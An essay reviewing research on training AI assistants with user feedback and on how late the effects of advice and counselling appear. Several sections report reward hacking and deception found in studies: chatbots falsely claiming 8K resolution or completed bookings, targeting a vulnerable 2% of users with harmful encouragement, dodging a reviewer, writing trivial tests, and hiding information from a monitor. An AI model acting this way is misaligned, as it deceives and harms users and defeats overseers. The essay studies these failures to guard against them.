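The most useful recent result for personal advice concerns when outcome training also teaches good process. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to check other models' solutions. The checker reasons in writing, labels each step as valid or not, and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Its reward depends only on that final prediction. After training on 3,200 solutions, one small model's score for locating the first faulty step in a mathematical solution rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100, although nobody had told it which steps were faulty.

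Fan and colleagues derive a lower bound on what such a checker must learn about steps:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is how much information the checker's written reasoning, Z, contains about whether the steps are correct, Y. On the right, D is whether the solution succeeds and R is the information the checker has before it starts to reason, so H(D | R) is its initial uncertainty about success. H_b(Pₑ) is the uncertainty that corresponds to its remaining error rate. The last term is the uncertainty about success that would remain if the checker were told exactly which steps were right. In mathematics that term is close to zero, because correct steps nearly always give a correct answer. So the checker can't become good at predicting success without learning about the steps.

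The link is weaker in tasks that require a model to use tools or hold a conversation. An attempt can fail without any single step being wrong, for example because the model never looked something up. On a set of such tasks, the same model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

The link may almost disappear for advice. Suppose half of an assistant's users get good advice and half get bad advice, and bad advice raises the chance of becoming lonelier from 10% to 12%. Knowing which advice a user received would remove less than a thousandth of a bit of uncertainty about whether she becomes lonelier, compared with the one bit of uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The first and last terms on the right side then almost cancel, and the bound guarantees nothing. A model could predict which users end up lonely as well as anyone while learning almost nothing about advice,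 because most causes of loneliness lie outside the conversation.

Conversation also differs from arithmetic in that an assistant can influence the user's opinion of it, whereas a model's solution can't change the answer key. Uesato and colleagues give the hypothetical case of an assistant trained on users' total satisfaction over many interactions. It could raise that total by nudging people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Bad working usually loses the model its reward in arithmetic, but manipulation could earn reward here. Uesato and colleagues expect outcome training to encourage sound process less in such domains than it did in their arithmetic experiments.

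### When satisfaction rises and results get worse

Liang and colleagues built a setting in which this happens and in which a computer can still calculate the true result. Their analysis begins with two ways of estimating what an interaction was worth to the user. U is the total value of everything that follows from it:

foresight value = the average of U over the states of the world the user believes in after the conversation

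hindsight value = the average of U over the states of the world that a separate model considers likely

The formulas for the foresight and hindsight values differ only in that the first uses the user's beliefs and the second uses those of a separate model, called a world model. Making the user too hopeful therefore raises the foresight value but not the hindsight value, as long as the world model doesn't receive the assistant's claims as input.

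In the main task, a customer wants to buy a product, such as a television, and has to choose one of three options or leave. She has one firm requirement, for example 8K resolution (a very sharp picture), and in some versions she also wants the lowest price. The chatbot can see a table with each option's price and eight features. The customer can't see the features, so she has to ask. Sometimes the table doesn't specify a feature, so the chatbot could bluff about it.

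The utility score depends only on what the customer buys. Leaving without a purchase scores 0, and buying a product that fails her requirement scores −1. If the product meets the requirement, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. For example, if the two suitable options are 8K televisions priced at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores about 0.77.

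The training used two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as chatbots and a larger one to play the customer. The simulated customer talked to chatbots from two shops and then picked the more satisfactory service. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for each task and trained the chatbots to produce the preferred kind of conversation.

As training went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. In the worst case, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility dropped to −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of those simulated customers must have bought something that failed their one requirement. In one conversation, the chatbot recommended the cheapest television and said it had 8K resolution, although its table gave no resolution for that model. Satisfaction and utility diverged in the same way when chatbots recommended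 restaurants and online courses.

The remedy is to ask for the rating later, in simulation. After the conversation, the simulated customer decides what to buy, and the world model simulates what happens next (she discovers, say, that the television isn't 8K). She compares the two shops only after that. Training on these delayed comparisons raised average utility to 0.18. The average rating fell to 0.41, as one would expect from a chatbot that no longer overpromises. Utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the small chatbot model served as its own world model.

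Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each person shopped in one scenario, rated the chatbot, learned whether the purchase met the requirement, rated it again, and chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
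| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Participants' immediate feedback did not distinguish the two chatbots, although there was a large difference in what people ended up with. This is good evidence from real people that immediate feedback can miss something important. But the delay was very short, as the median participant finished the whole study in just under five minutes. Participants also chose from a short menu of questions and read replies that the researchers had generated beforehand. The later result was a line of text about a product that participants had not actually bought.

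The hindsight method also failed in an example where a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight told her about only one suitable model, priced at $950, and didn't mention another at $770. In the usual version of the method, a buyer finds out about the product she bought but not about the ones she passed over, so training did little to reward the chatbot for mentioning them. Ruth, similarly, will never learn how things would have turned out on different advice.

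How far ahead the simulation has to look depends on how fast the consequences arrive. If it stops after N steps, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, the value it leaves out can be at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst things that can happen in a single step. The error shrinks exponentially, which sounds reassuring. But if a step is a day and each day counts for 1% less than the day before, a simulation that stops after a week can still miss up to 92% of the possible difference in value. It has to run for about 300 days to bring that down to 5%.

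### Harm aimed at a few users

The shopping chatbots misled customers in general, but a model could also learn which users it can mislead, which would be more troubling. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots directly on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of signal that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training in 2025. In each round, the current chatbot talked to simulated users, and training reinforced conversations with especially good ratings and discouraged those with especially bad ones. The updated chatbot was then used in the next round.

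The starting model was a version of Llama-3-8B that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test situations. The researchers wrote four kinds of situation in which some bad behaviour would please the user. In one, the chatbot tries to book a trip but the booking tool fails, unseen by the user, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, a user wants encouragement for a destructive habit, and the chatbot learned to give it. Such behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme.

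Users are unlikely to all reward encouragement of this kind, so the researchers divided the users in the counselling task into two groups. Most had backgrounds that suggested independence, and they rated sensible advice highly. The rest had backgrounds that hinted at gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, and they gave it good ratings when it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were in this vulnerable group, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so regardless of the exact wording of the hint.

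Both kinds of oversight can miss harm to such a small group. If the vulnerable 2% each lose half a standard deviation of well-being, average well-being falls by 0.01 standard deviations, which only an enormous study could detect. Conduct review has a better chance of finding the harm, but only if it includes conversations with vulnerable users. A reviewer who reads 430 real conversations chosen at random will see about nine vulnerable users and might notice that something is wrong, whereas standard test prompts may include none. When Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the chatbot that had trained with 2% vulnerable users, it scored no differently from the original model.

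They also tried two repairs. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, in some runs until these made up three quarters of it. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the counselling task, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the public tests. The second was automated conduct review, in which another model read each conversation and removed the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but it failed on the booking task, where the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead began to talk users out of their trips, asking whether they really wanted to go in such weather. The reviewing model was worse at recognising this as a problem. If a developer keeps rewarding satisfaction and adds a reviewer to catch abuses, training will favour whatever abuses the reviewer misses.

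Reading the model's reasoning offered little protection. When the researchers let the trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, so a reviewer who trusted that reasoning would have been reassured.

No real people took part. The researchers designed the ratings to reward bad behaviour, and they concede that one of their four situations is unrealistic in this respect. The experiment shows that ordinary training on ratings can produce targeting without anyone intending it if some users reward bad behaviour, but it can't show how many real users do so. Conversations also lasted only one or two turns, whereas someone like Ruth might come to depend on an assistant over hundreds. Attempts to train on conversations of up to ten turns were too unstable to show whether longer ones make the problem worse.

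### Approval before the results are in

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a training method that keeps long-range goals but removes observed results from the reward. The paper addresses *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by combining actions, none of which would have been enough alone. For instance, an assistant might encourage Ruth to rely on it in January because reliant users give better ratings in June, and a reviewer could find nothing wrong with any single message.

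In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns to choose the action a in situation s that makes this total as large as possible:

r(s₁, a₁) + γ·r(s₂, a₂) + γ²·r(s₃, a₃) + …

Everything that happens later feeds back into the value of the first action, so the model has a reason to set up later rewards by any route that works, including routes that no human would have thought of. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the total with

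r_I(s₁, a₁) + r_A(s₁, a₁)

Here r_I is the immediate reward for the action, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without seeing its results. The model can still learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would help. For example, the model gets no reward in January for encouraging reliance that would raise its reward in June, unless the overseer approves of reliance.

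In the main experiment, a model received a programming task in plain English and first wrote tests for a solution, each an example input with the correct output. Then it wrote a program. It earned one reward for writing valid, correct tests, whether or not they covered the difficult cases, and another for writing a program that passed them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, then programs that passed them without solving the task. Its measured reward was high, but it scored low on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA received the same rewards for each step, but the reward for its programs didn't reinforce its test-writing. Its measured reward was lower, but it wrote much better programs.

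The result held across ten runs. But the researchers had to start by instructing the model to behave like a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they think this affected how it learned. The task also had only two steps.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested what happens when approval depends on results. In another two-step task, they had a frozen copy of the model, which no longer learned, carry out the second step, then scored the result to compute the approval for the first step. The model in training learned to pass hidden information to the frozen copy in a form that a monitor didn't catch, and the reward hacking came back. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what it turns out to achieve.

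They point out that this puts them at odds with Liang and colleagues. They rank ways of producing approval by how much each depends on results. Having an overseer predict how useful an action will be is near the safe end. A prediction market or a team of researchers could make a better forecast but would be somewhat less safe, because the forecasters might predict a high score without caring how the model gets it. Simulated outcomes are near the unsafe end, just before real ones.

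The dispute depends on what the model can influence. In the shopping task, the television's resolution was fixed before the chatbot replied, so simulating its discovery was harmless. What happens to Ruth depends on how she reacts to the advice, and a simulation would have to include her reactions. An assistant trained hard against a simulated Ruth might find replies that make her simulated life go well for reasons unrelated to good advice. The objection to simulated outcomes therefore seems stronger for personal advice than for shopping. But an overseer's forecast is only as good as the overseer's understanding. If nobody knows whether it helps to challenge people early in a quarrel, MONA will train the assistant on whatever the overseer happens to believe. A developer could improve those beliefs with findings from earlier users, but if the findings came continually from the assistant in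 training, some of the old incentive would return.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not address reward hacking within a single step, such as sycophancy in an individual reply. An assistant can therefore agree with a user for two hundred evenings without any plan to do so, by making the same small mistake each evening. The model also still has a reason to deceive the overseer about its current action, and it may give up some good strategies that no overseer would have foreseen. In early 2025, the researchers did not recommend the method for the systems of the day and advised developers to monitor for reward hacking first.

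All this assumes a good overseer is available. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal overseer in a small simulated game with one that had itself learned from examples. With the ideal overseer, the model behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With the best learned overseer, it never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. The training runs were very short, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original work, so the model had little chance to learn to play the game, let alone to cheat. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a realistic overseer would still prevent cheating after enough training to make the model useful.

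### Simulated people and five-minute results

Most of these experiments about users rely on language models to play the users, and the models don't imitate people very well. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave 165 customer-service tasks to 451 real people and to 31 simulated users. On an index of resemblance to human behaviour and judgement, one group of people scored 92.7 out of 100 when compared with another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Simulated users were too cooperative, gave all their information at once and rarely pushed back when the assistant made a mistake. They also rated conversations too generously. GPT-5.1's overall ratings, for example, were higher than people's by 18% of the scale. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users.

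These flaws matter for personal advice because a simulated Ruth who seldom gets frustrated may not show when a reply has gone wrong, and one who is easily pleased will make most assistants look good. Simulated users also vary too little. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites evidence that testing with them hides differences between demographic groups. If harm falls mainly on a small minority, a simulator that produces mostly typical users will understate it. The researchers who studied the vulnerable 2% could find them only because they had deliberately included them among the simulated users.

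The choice of user simulator may also shape the assistant. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that developers who train assistants in simulation still mostly use role-playing models, which tend to be predictable and cooperative. An assistant trained only with such simulated users gets little practice with people who withhold information or change their minds.

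Liang and colleagues found some evidence that simulations can match people's choices. In ten scenarios, their simulated shoppers preferred the same shop as the human majority every time and made the same purchase decisions 95% of the time. But when shoppers choose a television to meet a stated requirement, they have little room to differ, so simulating that choice accurately is weak evidence that a model can predict whether two people will reconcile.

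Effects that take months are harder to simulate than a customer in the shopping task, where the later result was already in a table and the world model only had to return it. Ruth's case has no such table, so a world model would have to predict how six months of conversations affect her habits, her friendships and what she expects of other people, along with what her sister does in the meantime. It could produce plausible stories, and a developer could train on thousands of them in an afternoon. But someone would have to compare the stories with what happened to real people months after similar conversations to find out whether they were accurate.

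## How late psychological effects have appeared in earlier studies

Researchers have followed people for months, and sometimes decades, after counselling, mentoring or the arrival of a social network. Studies that measured the same groups several times show roughly when an effect appeared and whether the first measurement correctly indicated its direction.

### An hour of talking after an accident

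*Psychological debriefing* is the intervention that most resembles Ruth's evening conversations. Soon after a frightening event, a helper asks the person to describe it in detail, encourages them to express their feelings, and explains which reactions are common. Practitioners hoped that a single session would prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a condition in which people keep reliving the event, avoid reminders of it and stay on edge.

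In *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*, Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 133 adults with burns to psychological debriefing or no intervention. An interviewer who didn't know who had been debriefed saw 110 of the patients three and thirteen months later. At thirteen months, 26% of the debriefed group had PTSD, compared with 9% of the control group.

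Jonathan Bisson's thesis on the same trial, *The Effectiveness of Psychological Debriefing for Victims of Acute Burn Trauma* (2000), gives the scores at each stage for the 103 people who completed every stage, so its percentages differ slightly. Each cell below shows the debriefed group first and the control group second. Higher scores are worse.

| Measure | Before | 3 months | 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
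| Share with PTSD | not measured | 21% / 15% | 26% / 11% |
| Questionnaire on intrusive thoughts and avoidance (0 to 75) | 16.3 / 15.4 | 20.4 / 16.2 | 19.5 / 9.6 |
| Clinical interview about PTSD symptoms (0 to 136) | not measured | 24.9 / 15.9 | 22.9 / 13.6 |

On the questionnaire, the gap between the groups grew from one point to four and then to ten. Most of the later growth came from the control group recovering while the debriefed group stayed about the same. A study without a control group would have recorded a slight improvement after debriefing between the third and thirteenth months, and would have raised no concern. The effect looks late only on the questionnaire, however. On the clinical interview, the gap was already nine points at three months and hardly changed afterwards.

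Debriefing may not have caused the difference on the questionnaire. The debriefed patients had burns over 6.3% of their bodies on average, compared with 4.2% in the control group, and they were slightly more distressed before the session. The person who recruited the patients also held the list of random numbers, which could have let some of the more distressed patients into the debriefing group. When Bisson adjusted for burn size and initial distress, the difference was no longer statistically reliable. He concluded that debriefing had most likely neither helped nor harmed the patients.

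Of the patients who rated the debriefing's usefulness, 52% called it "definitely useful", but their later symptoms were no better than those of the others. This is an example of the thumbs-up problem in patients followed for more than a year. Bisson lists several other debriefing studies with the same pattern.

Session length was also misleading. Sessions ran from 20 minutes to two hours, and patients who talked longer tended to have worse symptoms a year later (a correlation of 0.49). But they also tended to have been more distressed beforehand (0.47), and people with little on their minds finished quickly. Anyone who compares heavy and light chatbot users will face the same confounding.

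A second trial followed people for longer. Doctors in Oxford offered a one-hour debriefing to a random half of 106 people in hospital after road accidents, mostly within two days. At four months, Hobbs, Mayou and colleagues found no benefit and some signs of harm (*A randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of road traffic accidents*, 1996). Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs reached 61 of the patients again after three years (*Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*, 2000). The debriefed patients reported more psychiatric symptoms, pain, money problems and trouble with everyday life than the others.

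The questionnaire on intrusive thoughts showed no reliable difference between the two groups as a whole. Mayou and colleagues then looked separately at the patients who had scored in the top quarter just after the accident. After three years, those who had received no debriefing had recovered and scored about the same as everyone else, while those who had received it still had symptoms. This gap was already there at four months, so a researcher who knew to look at the most distressed patients would have seen it then.

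That comparison rests on only 17 people, and the debriefed ones among them had worse injuries. Adjusting for the injuries weakened the result but did not remove it. An hour of conversation also seems unlikely to cause worse pain three years later, even though distress can make pain harder to bear, so the groups may have differed in some way that the injury scores missed. One possible mechanism, Mayou and colleagues speculated, was that the session led patients to dwell on the accident instead of putting it behind them. Two hundred evenings spent on one quarrel could plausibly have a similar effect.

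### A harm that showed within six weeks

In one trial of debriefing, a difference appeared within weeks for some participants. *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma* describes a trial of 236 adults in which one group went over their emotions, another learned about common reactions, and a third received nothing. The researchers measured symptoms after two weeks, six weeks and six months. Symptoms fell in all three groups, with no reliable difference between them. But among people who had been very on edge at the start, those who went over their emotions had more PTSD symptoms at six weeks than the control group.

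Other trials found little effect at any point. *The Effectiveness of Debriefing on the Mental Health of Rescue Teams* (2025) describes an experiment that followed 952 American peacekeepers for eight to nine months and found no significant overall effect of debriefing on PTSD or depression. *Revisiting the debriefing debate* (2023) pooled controlled studies of debriefing after traumatic events at work. Four of them found a significant benefit and one found significant harm, but the combined evidence showed no consistent benefit. The evidence that debriefing fails to prevent PTSD is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it causes harm, and the two best-known follow-ups are among the more alarming results in a mixed literature.

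### Boys who had a counsellor

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study is the usual example of a harm that took decades to appear. It began in 1939 in two Massachusetts cities to try to keep boys from poor families out of crime. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. Psychologists rated 650 boys on 142 characteristics and matched them in pairs, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair would have a counsellor. Counsellors visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, sent some to summer camp and advised their families. The other boys received no special services. Wartime shortages reduced the sample to 253 pairs, which researchers have followed up four times.

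Three years after the programme ended, 96 boys from the original treatment group had appeared in court, compared with 92 from the control group. After eleven years, 107 treated men and 95 control men had been convicted of a serious crime. The treated men had slightly fewer convictions in total, however (315 against 344). Neither follow-up found a statistically reliable effect.

About thirty years after the programme, Joan McCord traced over 500 of the participants (*A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects*, 1978). The treated men were more likely to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, to have high blood pressure or heart trouble, to work in low-prestige jobs and to have died before the age of 35. Among the men who had committed any crime, the treated men were also more likely to have committed at least two. Yet many of the treated men remembered the programme fondly. About two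 thirds felt it had helped them, according to NZ Skeptics, a society that examines doubtful claims.

If these harms are real, a follow-up of eleven years was too short to find them. But the third follow-up measured far more than the earlier ones. The first relied on court records, and the second added alcohol abuse, so some of the damage to health and work could have been there in 1956 without anyone looking for it. Measuring many outcomes also raises the chance that some will differ by luck. The finding on repeat offending compares only men who had offended, and the programme may have changed which men those were.

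McCord later found some evidence that troubled boys had encouraged each other's bad behaviour at summer camp, which could explain the harm. Counsellors had chosen which boys went, though, so those boys may have been heading for trouble anyway. If she was right, the harm started early, in the summers of the 1940s, but the records of the time didn't show it.

In the fourth follow-up, 72 years after the programme, Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) found no significant difference in deaths between treated and control men (*Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years*). Eighteen treated men and 14 control men had died before the age of 40. Welsh told Northeastern University, his employer, that the earlier mortality result "might have been a singular event". Many people have taken this to mean that the harm faded.

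The last follow-up left it unclear whether the treated men died sooner. By then 88% of the participants were dead, so comparing how many had died was uninformative. Comparing how soon they died is more useful, and it put the treated men's death rate 18% higher, with a plausible range from 2% lower to 41% higher. The new analysis also started with deaths before age 40, whereas McCord had used 35, so it didn't repeat her test exactly. It covered only deaths, so it didn't test her findings on drinking, work and mental illness.

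### Colleges that waited for Facebook

Nobody could assign American students at random to a world without Facebook, but the company's own launch came close. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, spread to other colleges in stages, and opened to the general public in September 2006, as Medical Xpress (2022) recounts. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the dates on which colleges received it with surveys of their students' mental health. The basic comparison is

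effect = (change at colleges that received Facebook) − (change over the same period at colleges still waiting)

Economists call this *difference-in-differences*. It removes any fixed difference between the colleges, so it doesn't matter if students at early colleges were always more anxious. It also removes anything that affected all the colleges at once. But it assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount at both kinds of college.

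Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, and more students said that poor mental health had affected their academic work. The effect grew with the number of semesters students had been able to use Facebook, so a survey soon after the launch would have shown its direction correctly but understated its size. Braghieri and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to students comparing their lives unfavourably with other people's.

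An average effect this small is hard to detect. By the earlier formula for comparing two groups, a randomised trial would need about 2,200 people in each group, and more if the researcher had to assign whole colleges. The estimate covers everyone at a college, including students who never joined Facebook, because it could change their social lives too.

The design can compare colleges with and without Facebook only while some are still waiting for it, and the whole launch took 31 months. After that, there were no colleges without Facebook to compare against, so the study can't show whether the effect levelled off, kept growing or faded as students got used to the site. A developer could use the same method by releasing a new version of an assistant in some regions first, but the comparison would last only as long as users in the other regions were willing to wait.

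### The interval between surveys

Most studies of chatbot users are panel studies with neither random assignment nor a staggered launch. The researcher chooses how long to leave between surveys. The usual analysis estimates a *cross-lagged coefficient*, which measures how well chatbot use at one survey predicts loneliness at the next, after adjusting for loneliness at the first.

Harry Gollob and Charles Reichardt pointed out in 1987 that the estimated size of an effect depends on the interval over which it is measured, because a cause takes time to act and its effect may then wear off. Dormann and Griffin (2015), in *Optimal Time Lags in Panel Studies*, worked out which interval makes an effect easiest to detect.

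A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 80% of any unusual rise in a person's chatbot use carries over into the following month, and so does 70% of any unusual loneliness. Each extra unit of use also adds 0.1 units of loneliness a month later. The effect of a one-off rise in use on loneliness k months later is then

0.1 × (0.8ᵏ − 0.7ᵏ) / (0.8 − 0.7)

which simplifies to 0.8ᵏ − 0.7ᵏ. The last column of the table shows a different quantity, the extra loneliness of someone who raises her use by one unit and keeps it there.

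| Months later | After a one-off rise in use | After a lasting rise in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 24 | 0.005 | 0.33 |

The one-off effect builds for about three and a half months and then decays. A researcher who surveys people once a year would find an effect about a third of its peak size and would need roughly ten times as many participants to detect it. With surveys two years apart, the effect would be nearly impossible to detect.

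A small coefficient after a year is therefore easy to misread. In this example, the lasting harm to anyone who keeps up the extra use is six times as large as the coefficient. The panel analysis estimates the remaining effect of an old rise in use, but Ruth, who talks to her assistant most evenings, would want to know the effect of continued use, shown in the last column. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn's year-long survey of chatbot users could be misread in the same way.

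The best interval depends on how quickly the two measures change. Doubling the harm from 0.1 to 0.2 would double every number in the table but leave the peak at three and a half months. If use and loneliness were more stable, with 95% and 90% carrying over each month, the peak would move to about thirteen months. Dormann and Griffin conclude that the best intervals are usually quite short, and call for more "shortitudinal" studies. That is good advice for moods and habits that shift from month to month, but less obviously right for things that change slowly, such as the number of close friends a person has.

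Measuring at the wrong interval can even reverse the sign of an effect. A post on Statistical Horizons, a website about statistical methods, describes what happens when chatbot use affects loneliness immediately but the analyst looks for the effect only at the next survey. In a common type of model that removes fixed differences between people, the expected estimate is minus half the true effect. A chatbot that immediately raised loneliness by 0.2 would appear to lower it by 0.1 at the next survey.

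Researchers who don't know how long to wait between measurements can vary the interval. Selig, Preacher and Little (2012) propose measuring people after different lags and modelling how the association changes with the lag. For a chatbot panel, this might mean surveying some users again after two weeks, others after two months and others after a year. This design needs no more interviews than a fixed interval, but fewer people are surveyed at each lag.

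### Which lags to plan for

These studies are famous partly because their results surprised people. A thirty-year follow-up that found what everybody expected would get much less attention, so a list of well-known cases will overstate how often harm arrives late. The peacekeeper trial offsets this slightly, and there are probably many dull follow-ups like it.

The interventions also differ from a chatbot in ways that could lengthen or shorten the lag. Debriefing is one session with a person, days after an injury. An assistant is available every night, so any effect has more chances to accumulate, though the user can stop when it isn't helping. The counsellors in Massachusetts worked with children for years. Facebook seems to have harmed students by showing them other people's lives, which a private conversation with an assistant doesn't do.

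With those reservations, the evidence best supports lags of between six weeks and about a year. Harm appeared at six weeks in the emotional debriefing trial, and both of the alarming debriefing trials had warning signs at three or four months, though only on one measure or among the most distressed patients. The full gap on the burn trial's questionnaire appeared only at thirteen months. The Facebook study extends the range to about two years for continuing exposure. The thirty-year findings are too uncertain to justify planning for decades, but they show that a null result on a narrow measure, such as court records, doesn't rule out effects on the rest of people's lives.

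These findings suggest measuring chatbot users by the sixth week, again at three or four months, and again at a year or slightly later. Measurements should continue after the exposure stops, because in one trial where people gave up AI, some effects appeared only after the trial ended. Researchers should measure symptoms and daily functioning as well as satisfaction, and should decide in advance to look separately at the people who were worst off at the start.

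## Randomised trials with chatbot users

Random assignment removes confounding, even from unmeasured causes, but only for what is assigned at random. Most chatbot trials randomise which chatbot people get or what they talk about, while participants choose how long to talk, whether to follow the instructions and whether to answer the last survey. The main trials have also lasted only two to six weeks, whereas the earlier studies of debriefing and Facebook suggest that effects take between six weeks and about a year to appear. A trial that finds no effect at four weeks is therefore weak evidence about effects at six months.

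### One trial with two sets of results

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

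Fang and colleagues could compare voice with text, or personal topics with other topics, but because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, they couldn't tell whether a month with it left people better or worse off than a month without it. If ChatGPT had made all nine groups lonelier by the same amount, comparing the groups would not have shown it.

The trial's published results have changed. The text dated 25 March 2025 reports differences between conditions, and *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint summary by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, lists some of them. Using voice briefly was associated with better well-being, and using it for long periods every day with worse. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness, but with less dependence and problematic use at moderate levels of use. The abstract of another version, *How AI and Human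 Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the conditions. This is almost certainly the later version, because recent papers such as *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cite the trial with "extended" in its title. Anyone who quotes the March differences as the trial's findings is probably quoting results that its researchers no longer report.

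Such differences could easily appear and disappear by chance. Four outcomes, with two contrasts between modes and two between kinds of conversation, make 16 comparisons. If the conditions had no effect and the comparisons were independent, a trial like this would produce at least one "significant" difference more than half the time, unless the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Some of the March findings also depended on how long people used the chatbot, which was not randomly assigned.

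The later result isn't strong evidence that the conditions make no difference. Each mode had about 327 users. By the usual formula, a comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, or 0.18 after adjusting for where people started. It would usually miss an effect the size of Facebook's, which was 0.085 standard deviations.

Fang and colleagues found that both the model and the users behaved differently across conditions, although the four outcomes did not differ. The trial can't show whether those differences in conduct have no effect on people's lives or have effects too small or too slow to detect in 981 people over four weeks.

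The later abstract reports that people who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Average use was 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, but it ranged from about one minute to 28. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and a bad month could lead someone both to talk more and to end up lonelier, as with session length in the burn trial. The joint summary from OpenAI and MIT describes the link as a correlation that doesn't establish a cause.

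*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a more favourable trial, found the opposite correlation, with loneliness falling further among participants who sent a chatbot more messages. That analysis was exploratory and only just statistically significant, and it has the same flaw, since people who enjoy a chatbot and benefit from it will probably write to it more. A researcher would have to assign the number of minutes at random to learn whether Ruth would be better off talking less.

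### What people wanted afterwards

Before and after the 28 days, the same 981 people also reported whether they would choose an AI system or a human to talk to about personal matters, a question separate from the four main outcomes. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that daily conversations shifted these preferences from people towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. The study assigned people to personal conversations at random. It measured what people said they would choose, and nobody checked whether they went on to confide less in their friends.

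Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments on single conversations. Participants said whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. The shift occurred regardless of which partner people had originally wanted.

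Participants rated the AI's support above a human's mainly when they had asked for an AI. But when another model graded the AI's replies for empathy, the grades did not differ between people who had wanted an AI and people who hadn't. Users with different expectations can therefore rate the same conduct differently, which is another reason not to treat a thumbs-up as a review of conduct. This also makes most trials harder to interpret, because they give an assistant to many people who would never have looked for one. Ruth did look for one, so a trial's average result may not describe her.

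### Turning warmth up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute randomised the assistant's conduct itself. They wanted to know what happens when a model behaves as if it were looking for a relationship, by joking, disclosing things about "itself", claiming to have feelings and showing a personal interest in the user.

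To set the dose, they found a direction v in the model's internal activations that corresponds to this behaviour. While the model wrote, they replaced its internal state h with

h + λ·v

The model was cold and formal at λ = −1, behaved as usual at 0, and was warmest at +1. Users can override a developer's instruction to "be friendly" more easily than a change to the model's activations. In a preliminary study with 297 people, relationship-seeking behaviour rose in proportion to λ, and the replies lost little coherence.

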